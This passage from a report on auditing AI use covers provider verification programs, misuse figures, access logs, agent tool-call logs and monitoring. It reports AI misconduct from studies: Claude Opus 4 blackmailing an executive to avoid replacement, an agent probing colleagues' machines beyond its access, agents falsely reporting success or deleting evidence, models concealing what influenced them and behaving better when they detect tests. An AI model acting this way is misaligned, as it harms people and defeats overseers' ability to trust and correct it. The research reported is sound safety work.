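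OpenAI says individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key. They must also pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI may ask organizations about their security expertise and the work they plan to do. The legal terms for organizations appear in English in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of an application form. Under these terms, a false or misleading answer is a material breach of contract, and the customer must tell OpenAI if an answer stops being true. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says the requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

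Even after approval, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming app, must turn on a Daybreak switch to relax the restrictions. The switch is off by default and works rather like a stated-purpose field with one option. Users who turn it on indicate to OpenAI that they want help with security work, but not whose system they are working on.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work covered | What applicants must provide | User limit | Target for a decision |
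|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Proof of identity, a description of the work, assurances about account security | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, writing attack tools | Further evidence, such as a testing accreditation or professional certifications | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Evidence of authority to test them, which Anthropic reviews with the U.S. government | 25 | None |

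Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with someone other than the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. After approval, it normally requires customers to let it retain their data, and its staff can review conversations flagged by software. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. However, some organizations are exempt from data retention and can use the program internally without leaving Anthropic a lasting log. Misuse by one of their employees would be much harder for Anthropic to investigate.

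### What verification leaves unchecked

These checks mostly establish who customers are and what kind of work they do. They can make it much more likely that a request comes from an honest customer. Suppose that of every 1,000 customers asking for help with attacks, 100 are criminals and 900 are honest testers, and that verification screens out 90% of the criminals and 10% of the testers. That leaves 10 criminals and 810 testers, so the criminal share falls from 10% to about 1.2%. But the remaining 10 criminals are those with the most convincing documents, and a reviewer may scrutinize their requests less as a result.

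Verification doesn't establish that a tester has permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for the Red Team tier to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is only a declaration about future conduct. A signed authorization naming the system would be the equivalent of a case number, and software could compare the named system with the one the customer's requests actually concern. In their published instructions, neither company asks for such an authorization before each job.

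The customer's own managers can make that comparison more easily, since they know which clients have hired the firm. They also have a reason to do it, because OpenAI's terms require an organization to report suspected misuse immediately and to cover third-party claims that arise if anyone uses its approved accounts in breach of the terms. A firm with 50 approved testers would be wise to check a few of their conversations against its contracts.

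OpenAI has similar programs for biology, where information that helps a vaccine researcher might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the company would reserve its specialized model, GPT-Rosalind, for organizations with strong security and governance that do legitimate research to improve human health. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organizations worldwide have been able to get access since September. A separate program covers the company's general models, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organization and proposed uses.

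The biology programs appear to assess the institution more than the individual experiment. Laboratories often need a biosafety committee's approval for hazardous projects, and the approval number could serve as a checkable reason for a sensitive series of requests. This suggestion is an inference from police use of case numbers.

### What a conversation reveals

A conversation with an AI often reveals far more about its purpose than a license plate search does. Someone who asks for forty versions of a message from a fake bank has largely revealed the purpose, whatever reason they give. Software can also read every conversation, which removes the main weakness of a 1% random audit. The chance of detection then depends almost entirely on whether the software, or the person who reviews its flags, recognizes the misuse.

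Misuse is hardest to recognize in security and biology, because honest and dishonest users can make identical requests. Anthropic's security program bans requests with "stated malicious intent" in every tier, but that rule, like Flock's filter for forbidden keywords, catches only people who state a bad purpose. This is presumably why providers add identity checks in these two fields.

The idea that monitoring deters any of these customers is an inference from other fields. Hospital employees and Indonesian village officials behaved better once they knew someone was checking, but they couldn't start again under another name. The inference is stronger for verified customers, who would find it much harder to replace a passport or a company's reputation than an email address.

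### Resold accounts and open models

A log is much less useful if the named customer isn't the person using the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quoted the agency's explanation that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's own programs use a model, and an illegal reseller lets strangers use it through somebody else's account. The provider's log then shows the account of the reseller or of someone whose credentials the reseller has stolen.

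Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole several companies' API keys, the codes that identify a customer's programs to the provider. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An officer who borrows a colleague's login also obscures who used the tool, but the colleague is easy to find and question.

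Better account security can limit the use of stolen keys and passwords. Members of Anthropic's Defense tier must replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would have worked for at most a week instead of three. The tier will stop accepting long-lived keys on December 15, 2026. Physical security keys prevent a thief from signing in with a stolen password. Neither measure stops a customer from willingly sending requests on behalf of someone else, which OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid without approval.

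Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can use them privately, and the only log is one the user decides to keep. Stricter monitoring by OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore push some attackers toward open models instead of stopping them. The monitoring would still be worthwhile if the open models were less capable, but the provider would see only that an account was no longer in use.

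OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that even attackers who stay with commercial providers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each provider might see only a harmless-looking part, such as a translation or a piece of code. Police agencies that share plate readers have a similar problem, but at least their searches pass through a single vendor's system.

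### What providers publish about misuse

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, compared with the 690,000 Anthropic reported for the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure averages about 63,000 bans a day, so software must make most of the decisions with little or no human review.

The total number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many people tried to do harm. It includes bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region, and the company doesn't break it down by reason. One person can also open thousands of accounts. The increase since 2025 could come from more customers, more automated sign-ups, better detection or stricter rules.

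Appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistaken. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is 11% of the appeals but 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate is probably higher than 0.4%, because some wrongly banned users will have given up or opened another account. It is probably lower than 11%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Detailed case reports explain what particular offenders did, but Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report covers seven kinds of harm, from fraud to surveillance. Except for one case of copying a model's abilities without permission, none involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. This could mean that the stricter safeguards on those models work, that offenders preferred cheaper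 models with fewer safeguards, or that Anthropic missed the misuse. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, but these were only the cases with enough detail to study.

Providers also give some information on how they find misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection software, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, but doesn't say how many cases come from each. OpenAI's reports show that outside information can be decisive. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says a lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation of a scam network in Cambodia. *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked a group of accounts to hackers whom security companies had already publicly described. In at least one instance, someone had reportedly used the same email address to register with ChatGPT and to send fraudulent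 messages.

Anthropic publishes a breakdown by detection method for one type of misuse. Of the 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse it sent to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from comparing uploads with known images, and 2,018 from software that recognizes new images. A similar breakdown for security bans would show how much the company depends on tips. Providers could also report how long accounts had been misusing a model before they were banned, and how many verified customers lost access. As with Flock's pattern detection, the most informative figure would be what share of the offenders exposed by outsiders the provider's software had already flagged.

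### Employees using an employer's account

An employer is better placed than the provider to judge whether a conversation had a proper purpose, because it knows the employee's job and current projects and can ask the employee about anything odd. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, may view, share and delete employees' content and read logs of their activity, according to ConductAtlas' *Enterprise Administrator Content Access and Logging*, a summary of OpenAI's terms.

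But as the California inspection showed, permission to read a log does not mean that anyone reads it. An employer that wants to use its logs for more than later disputes would have to assign someone to read them. The hospital trial suggests that a prompt, polite email about a questionable conversation might do more than an annual policy reminder. This is again an inference, since reading a patient's chart without permission is a much clearer violation than most questionable uses of an AI model.

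Employees can also avoid the employer's log by using a personal account on their own phone. BlackFog, a security company, points out that a business then cannot see what its staff enter. If an employer reads every conversation closely, staff may move their most sensitive ones elsewhere, including innocent ones about an illness or a difficult manager. The log would then show fewer problems, but the employer would know less about how staff used AI. Where the model can also open company files or send messages by itself, the employer needs to log those actions too.

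### The provider's own staff

A provider's employee who reads a former partner's conversations is misusing the system in the same way as a tax clerk who opens a relative's return, and may learn much more. Anthropic says its employees cannot see consumers' conversations by default. The exceptions are conversations that users agree to share as feedback and those that designated safety staff need to read to enforce the company's rules. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company removes the link to a user's identity before anyone reviews conversations that the user has allowed it to use for training. To study how people use Claude in general, Anthropic has software called Clio, which shows staff only combined patterns, not the conversations themselves.

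According to Cape, a phone company that sells privacy services, OpenAI's policy allows a limited number of authorized employees to open conversations, for example to investigate abuse or help with an account problem. OpenAI says it documents all such access and trains the employees first.

For staff who keep access to conversations, it matters whether anyone checks the log of who opened what. Anthropic's transparency page includes figures for bans, child-safety reports and appeals, but not how often staff opened conversations, how many of those accesses the company audited, or whether any were improper.

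Such audits should be easier for AI providers than for police. Most proper access by safety staff begins with a flag, an appeal or a request for help, each of which leaves a record. Software could look for a matching record before opening a conversation, which would be a stricter version of Fabbri and LeFevre's check on medical charts. Missing records should be less of a problem than in hospitals, because safety teams work almost entirely through such records. It is not publicly known whether either company has such a check.

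### The privacy cost of reading everything

A complete audit of AI conversations exposes what customers asked about their health, marriages, debts and legal troubles, whereas an audit of police license plate searches mostly exposes what officers did at work. Software does the first reading, but its false alarms lead people to read innocent conversations too. If a provider handled 100 million conversations a day and its software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, staff would have reason to open 100,000 innocent conversations daily.

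A flag can also change what the provider does with a conversation. Anthropic lets users opt out of having their conversations used to improve its models, but under the privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, the opt-out doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review. Someone who writes candidly about a frightening subject is more likely to trigger a flag and so lose the opt-out for that conversation.

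Governments can also obtain stored conversations if they have the legal power to demand them. Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024, the narrowest range it gives. American agencies can ask the company to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek an order to obtain it. Identity checks make these records more sensitive because they can connect a conversation to a passport instead of an email address.

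People may respond by asking AI fewer questions, much as some FBI officials worried that employees were running fewer searches. A teenager worried about a pregnancy might have an even stronger reason not to ask. That is an inference too, and the effect would be hard to measure.

For security professionals, the log itself is a risk because it may describe weaknesses their organizations haven't yet fixed. That would make it valuable to the attackers the verification programs are meant to exclude. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which should reduce the harm from a break-in at Anthropic. But if an organization can also delete the data, it will control the main evidence of its own misuse. The police chief in Braselton might have had the same control over the record of his searches if Flock had not held a copy.

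## Stated reasons and action logs of AI agents

An AI agent can act on its own output, whereas someone who misuses a chatbot has to act on its answer themselves. The agent's operator (the company or person running it) connects it to tools such as a customer database, an email account or a payment system, and each request the agent sends to a tool is a tool call. This access makes the agent an insider too, and it may misuse the access because it misunderstood the task or pursued it too persistently.

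### One tool call as a log entry

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. The log entry for one tool call might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 3, 2026, 14:12:07 UTC | Logging software |
| Agent | Refund agent 4, with its model version | Logging software |
| Responsible person | Supervisor of the refunds team | The shop, when it set up the agent |
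| Assigned task | Refund order 48213 | The shop's order system |
| Tool | Customer database, read only | Logging software |
| Inputs | Customer record for order 48213 | The agent's request, copied by the software |
| Result | One record returned | The database |
| Reason | "I need the payment method to issue the refund." | The model |

According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically concentrate on inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. An operator who also wants to record the responsible person, the task and the reason may have to add them.

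In an agent's action log, as in a plate-reader log, the reason is the only field that depends entirely on what the user being checked chooses to write. But an agent can fill in that field in much less time than a person can. The British government wanted to save police officers up to 1.5 million hours of typing a year. A model can write a full sentence for each call in a second or two.

An agent also usually receives its task before it starts work. The refund agent, for example, had an order number before its first call, so a reviewer can compare the call with the order without relying on the model's explanation.

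### Whose name the log shows

Many people let an agent read their email or edit their files through their own accounts. If the agent opens a salary file at 3 a.m., the log may show only that the employee's account opened it. The employee may have asked for the file, or the agent may have opened it unprompted during another task while the employee was asleep. An employee who did ask for the file can also blame the agent.

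Misuse of an employee's login by an agent is harder to resolve than misuse of a borrowed police login, because the employee may not know what happened. With the police login, at least one of two people knows who ran the search. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that found a resource missing and, without a good reason, began exploring other machines under its owner's access. The agent also tried and failed to enter machines belonging to the owner's colleagues. An investigator who saw only the owner's name on those attempts would have questioned the owner, who had not made them.

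The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own identity and log it alongside the identity of the person the agent is working for. Microsoft does something similar with Copilot, the assistant in its office software. When Copilot opens a file for a user, the log contains a Copilot record instead of the ordinary record of a user opening a file.

To show who is responsible, the log needs the person's instruction as well as the two names, because the agent may make the same call at the person's request or on its own initiative. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight, which a list of system events does not capture.

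### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Police auditors can rarely find out why an officer really ran a search, but researchers who study AI models can supply the real reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favors one of the answers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

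In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early test of whether models acknowledge hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Both models are now old, but Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, some of them newer, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

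Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates. A customer's insistence could similarly sway the refund agent's decision without appearing in the reason it gives.

The exact percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers, and the highest rate was almost 13 percentage points above the lowest.

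A larger gap appeared between the models' visible answers and the reasoning they write out beforehand, which an ordinary user may never see. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, a keyword count showed that about 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. Some of the difference may arise because an answer is much shorter than the reasoning behind it.

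The reason in a tool-call log resembles the visible answer, since the model writes it for others to read. An operator should therefore also store the underlying reasoning, if the provider makes it available. These percentages may not apply to tool calls, which are quite unlike exam questions, but the gap is large enough to justify keeping both the stated reason and the underlying reasoning.

Even the underlying reasoning can be misleading. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test that forced an agent to begin its reasoning from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. The agent's final answer was nearly identical to its answer without the premise. Ignoring the false premise was the better outcome, but it means that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on "Reasoning Theater", in which models settle on an answer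 early and keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

An AI agent can state its reasoning openly and still take the wrong action. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models that behave safely in text do not reliably do so in their tool calls. It includes a measure for cases in which a model writes explicitly about the risk but still makes the forbidden call. Reading the reasoning would help a reviewer catch these cases, much as anyone who knew the policy in Akron could have questioned the entry "activist recording".

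A false reason from an agent is also weaker evidence of deception than one from a person. The Milwaukee officer knew that "investigation" was false, but a model can write a plausible, wrong explanation without intending to deceive anyone. An investigator who finds one can conclude that the explanation is unreliable, but not that the agent was concealing anything.

### What agents report about their own work

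Many operators read only the summary that an agent writes when it finishes. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compared such summaries with independent records. Module shadowing happens when a program tries to load a standard component but instead loads a local file with the same name, which an attacker may have put there. In the tests, this local file left a marker when it ran.

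The file ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned the security problem in their final reports in only 13 (21%). That figure overstates how often the agents reported the problem accurately, because the researchers counted any mention, including false ones. In one trial, an agent using the model glm-5.3 reported that the file had never run, although the independent log showed it had run 19 times.

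The folder's final state was not reliable evidence either. An agent using gpt-5.6-luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of its work in another, possibly as ordinary tidying up. In a further trial, the file never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had a separate history of every file change and could link it to the agent's commands.

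Misreporting also occurs in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. This figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work overall. The same paper cites experiments in which Guo and colleagues made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files. Agents sometimes concealed the obstacle and reported success.

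These false reports are easier to catch than a false reason for a police search, because the agent's tool records can contradict them, provided the log is complete. If an agent reports that it ran all the tests and the log contains no such call, software can flag the report before anyone relies on it.

### A gap in Microsoft Copilot's audit log

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, the technology chief of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving a proper record in the audit log. His account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, explains that if a user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, the log did not show that Copilot had opened it. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) specifies that the detail missing from the log was the file's name.

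An employee preparing to join a competitor could have used this gap to read confidential files without leaving a usable trace. It could also happen by accident. Korman noticed incomplete entries while trying to generate logs to test another product. A user who just wanted a short summary without links could have caused the same gap, and nobody reading the log would have known.

Michael Bargury, the technology chief of another security company, had reported the problem to Microsoft a year before Korman did. Microsoft classified Korman's report as "important" and scheduled the full fix for August 17, but told Korman it did not plan to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reported that Microsoft had told neither the affected customers nor the public. The fix could not restore the missing names, so customers who relied on older logs needed to know that those logs might be incomplete.

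The FBI's filter for Americans' messages also failed to record one way of reaching the data. New features can easily create such gaps. Datadog Security Labs found another in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, where changes to some agent settings did not generate the log events described in Microsoft's documentation. An insider who can change an agent's permissions without leaving a record can misuse it in ways that reviewers could not explain from its tool calls alone.

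Keeping the record outside the assistant would make such gaps less likely. Copilot can summarize a file only if the storage system delivers it, so the storage system can log each delivery regardless of how Copilot words its answer. An operator can also test the log by having an agent open a few harmless files in different ways and checking that every access is recorded.

### Whether an agent can be deterred

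Becker's model depends on a penalty, and it is unclear what would count as one for an AI agent, which has no salary or professional license to lose and no family to face. The operator can shut the agent down, but there is little reason to assume that this deters it as dismissal deters an employee.

The people around the agent can still be deterred. An employee who tells an agent to fetch a neighbor's file risks the same punishment as one who opens it personally, if the log preserves the instruction. A company that expects to pay for a data leak has a reason to restrict its agents and read their logs.

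Developers can also train a model not to repeat misconduct they have found. This is closer to correction than deterrence because it changes the model directly, whether or not the model expects to be caught. As with people in organizations, penalizing a model for what its reasoning reveals may teach it to write harmless-looking reasoning instead of behaving better. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) devotes a section to monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade.

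Models behave differently when they appear to believe they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was in a test.

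This is like an employee behaving better when an auditor is in the room, but the comparison between the two groups of runs has weaknesses. The researchers did not assign the model's belief at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The model's stated belief is also open to the same doubts as its stated reasons. Later in 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported stronger evidence. It found that awareness of being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions, and that unawareness caused them to take more.

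Neither study shows that the models feared a penalty. The models may have learned in training to behave carefully in situations that resemble a test. Operators mainly need to know whether a notice such as "a person will review this call" reduces misuse. This is unusually easy to study with agents because an operator can run the same thousand tasks with and without the notice, which no police department could do with its officers.

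The same sensitivity makes safety tests less informative. Suppose a model misbehaves at the rates from Anthropic's experiment, 6.5% when it thinks it is being tested and 55.1% when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognized 90% of its tests, its measured rate would be 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%, or about 11%. If the model recognized more of the tests, its measured rate would fall further, even if its conduct in real work stayed the same.

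Developers therefore also need evidence from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses awareness of evaluations together with whether test results hold elsewhere. Besides fixed tests, it covers monitoring during training and real use, simulated deployments, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Logs of real work are valuable because they record what an agent did in situations nobody staged, although an agent might still mistake real work for a test, or the reverse.

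### An agent that requests the whole customer table

Suppose the refund agent, assigned to order 48213, requests all 400,000 customer records instead of one. It may have written a careless query, or it may be looking for something unrelated to the refund. Its stated reason, "I need customer data to verify the refund", applies to only one of those records.

The shop handles 10,000 refunds a day at six tool calls each, so the agents make 60,000 calls a day. The table compares four controls, assuming that a proper audit or review takes one minute and a quick approval takes ten seconds.

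| Control | Records the agent receives | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason, with a 1% random audit | All 400,000 | 10 hours |
| Automatic match against the assigned order, with staff reviewing mismatches | None, unless a reviewer wrongly allows it | 10 hours, if 1% of calls fail the match |
| Permission limited to the assigned order, with staff handling exceptions | None beyond that order | 10 hours, if 1% of calls need an exception |
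| Human pre-approval of every call | None, if the approver notices the problem | 167 hours |

With a free-text reason, the database delivers the whole table immediately. There is then a 1% chance that an auditor will read the entry. The auditor would probably recognize the problem from the number of records alone, but the agent would already have the data.

The automatic match takes no more staff time in this example and stops the request before any data leaves the database. It works only if the software takes the order number from the shop's own system. If the agent can supply the number itself, it can cite a real but irrelevant order, just as an officer can cite an unrelated case number. The software also has to compare the records requested with the order. If it only confirmed that order 48213 was open, the agent could still retrieve the whole table.

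Narrow permissions go further by making the full table unavailable to the agent, so nobody has to decide whether a request for it was misuse or a mistake. A hospital can't do this for a nurse, but the shop knows in advance which order it has assigned. It could grant access to that order's records when the task begins and withdraw it when the task ends. Some legitimate requests will fail, for example when a customer has two accounts, and a person will have to handle them.

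Having people approve every call in advance would take about 21 employees working eight-hour shifts. Each would approve 2,880 calls a day, nearly all of them routine, and could easily approve a dangerous one out of habit. If people review only the 600 calls that the software couldn't match, they have a minute for each and a reason to look closely.

The shop would do best to combine narrow permissions with human approval for exceptions. It could also keep the stated reason, which takes almost no effort to record and may help the approver understand what the agent was trying to do. But the approver should check the reason against the order before accepting it.

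This arrangement suits refunds because the task is specific. If a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell in October, reading the whole customer table may be reasonable, and there is no order number to match. The operator could still remove names and addresses from the data, or give the agent only totals.

Checking calls one at a time can also miss problems that arise from the sequence. OpenAI found during internal use of a long-running model that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. For example, an agent allowed to open any single customer record could read all 400,000 in separate calls. Software would have to count the records opened during the whole task to detect this.

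### How OpenAI monitors its agents

OpenAI first used this long-running model internally under limited, monitored conditions. After seeing unwanted behavior that its earlier tests had missed, the company paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole task. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. This is pre-approval that applies only after something looks wrong, so it takes far less of the user's time than approving every call.

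OpenAI then replayed past cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and that what they missed was all low in severity. However, the set of cases was small, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same behavior in the replay. The first version of the safeguards also interrupted users too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

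The company's October 2026 account describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, which check the model's internal calculations, rather than what it writes, for signs of misconduct. Next come a model that reviews the agent's activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Presumably each layer passes on fewer cases than it receives, so people have to examine only a few.

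This arrangement depends much less on the agent's explanation than a stated-purpose field does. A probe might detect a problem that appears in neither the agent's stated reason nor its reasoning, though probes can also be wrong. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It checks the monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and testers' attempts to defeat it.

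Outside testing has shown why these checks are needed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood in July.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also describes controls the company uses in addition to monitoring. Sandboxes confine an agent to an isolated computer environment, and safeguards block certain actions. Unlike the log, these controls can prevent harm even when no monitor recognizes the agent's purpose.

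### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

OpenAI chose most of these arrangements itself. The European Union's AI Act will require logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

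The duties depend on a system's purpose, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered, because Annex III includes hiring, but the shop's refund agent probably would not be, even if it could open a lot of customer data.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from camera footage. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result, but the article does not list a stated reason for the use.

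The Act deals with the purpose of police searches separately. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, officers who want to use such a system to find a suspect in recorded footage generally need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours. They must also document each use in the relevant police file, so an inspector can compare the search with a real investigation.

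Organizations that use high-risk systems must monitor their operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems. Both must keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it. In Milwaukee, the investigation began more than six months after the officer's last search, so a department that kept its logs for only the minimum period could already have deleted the evidence.
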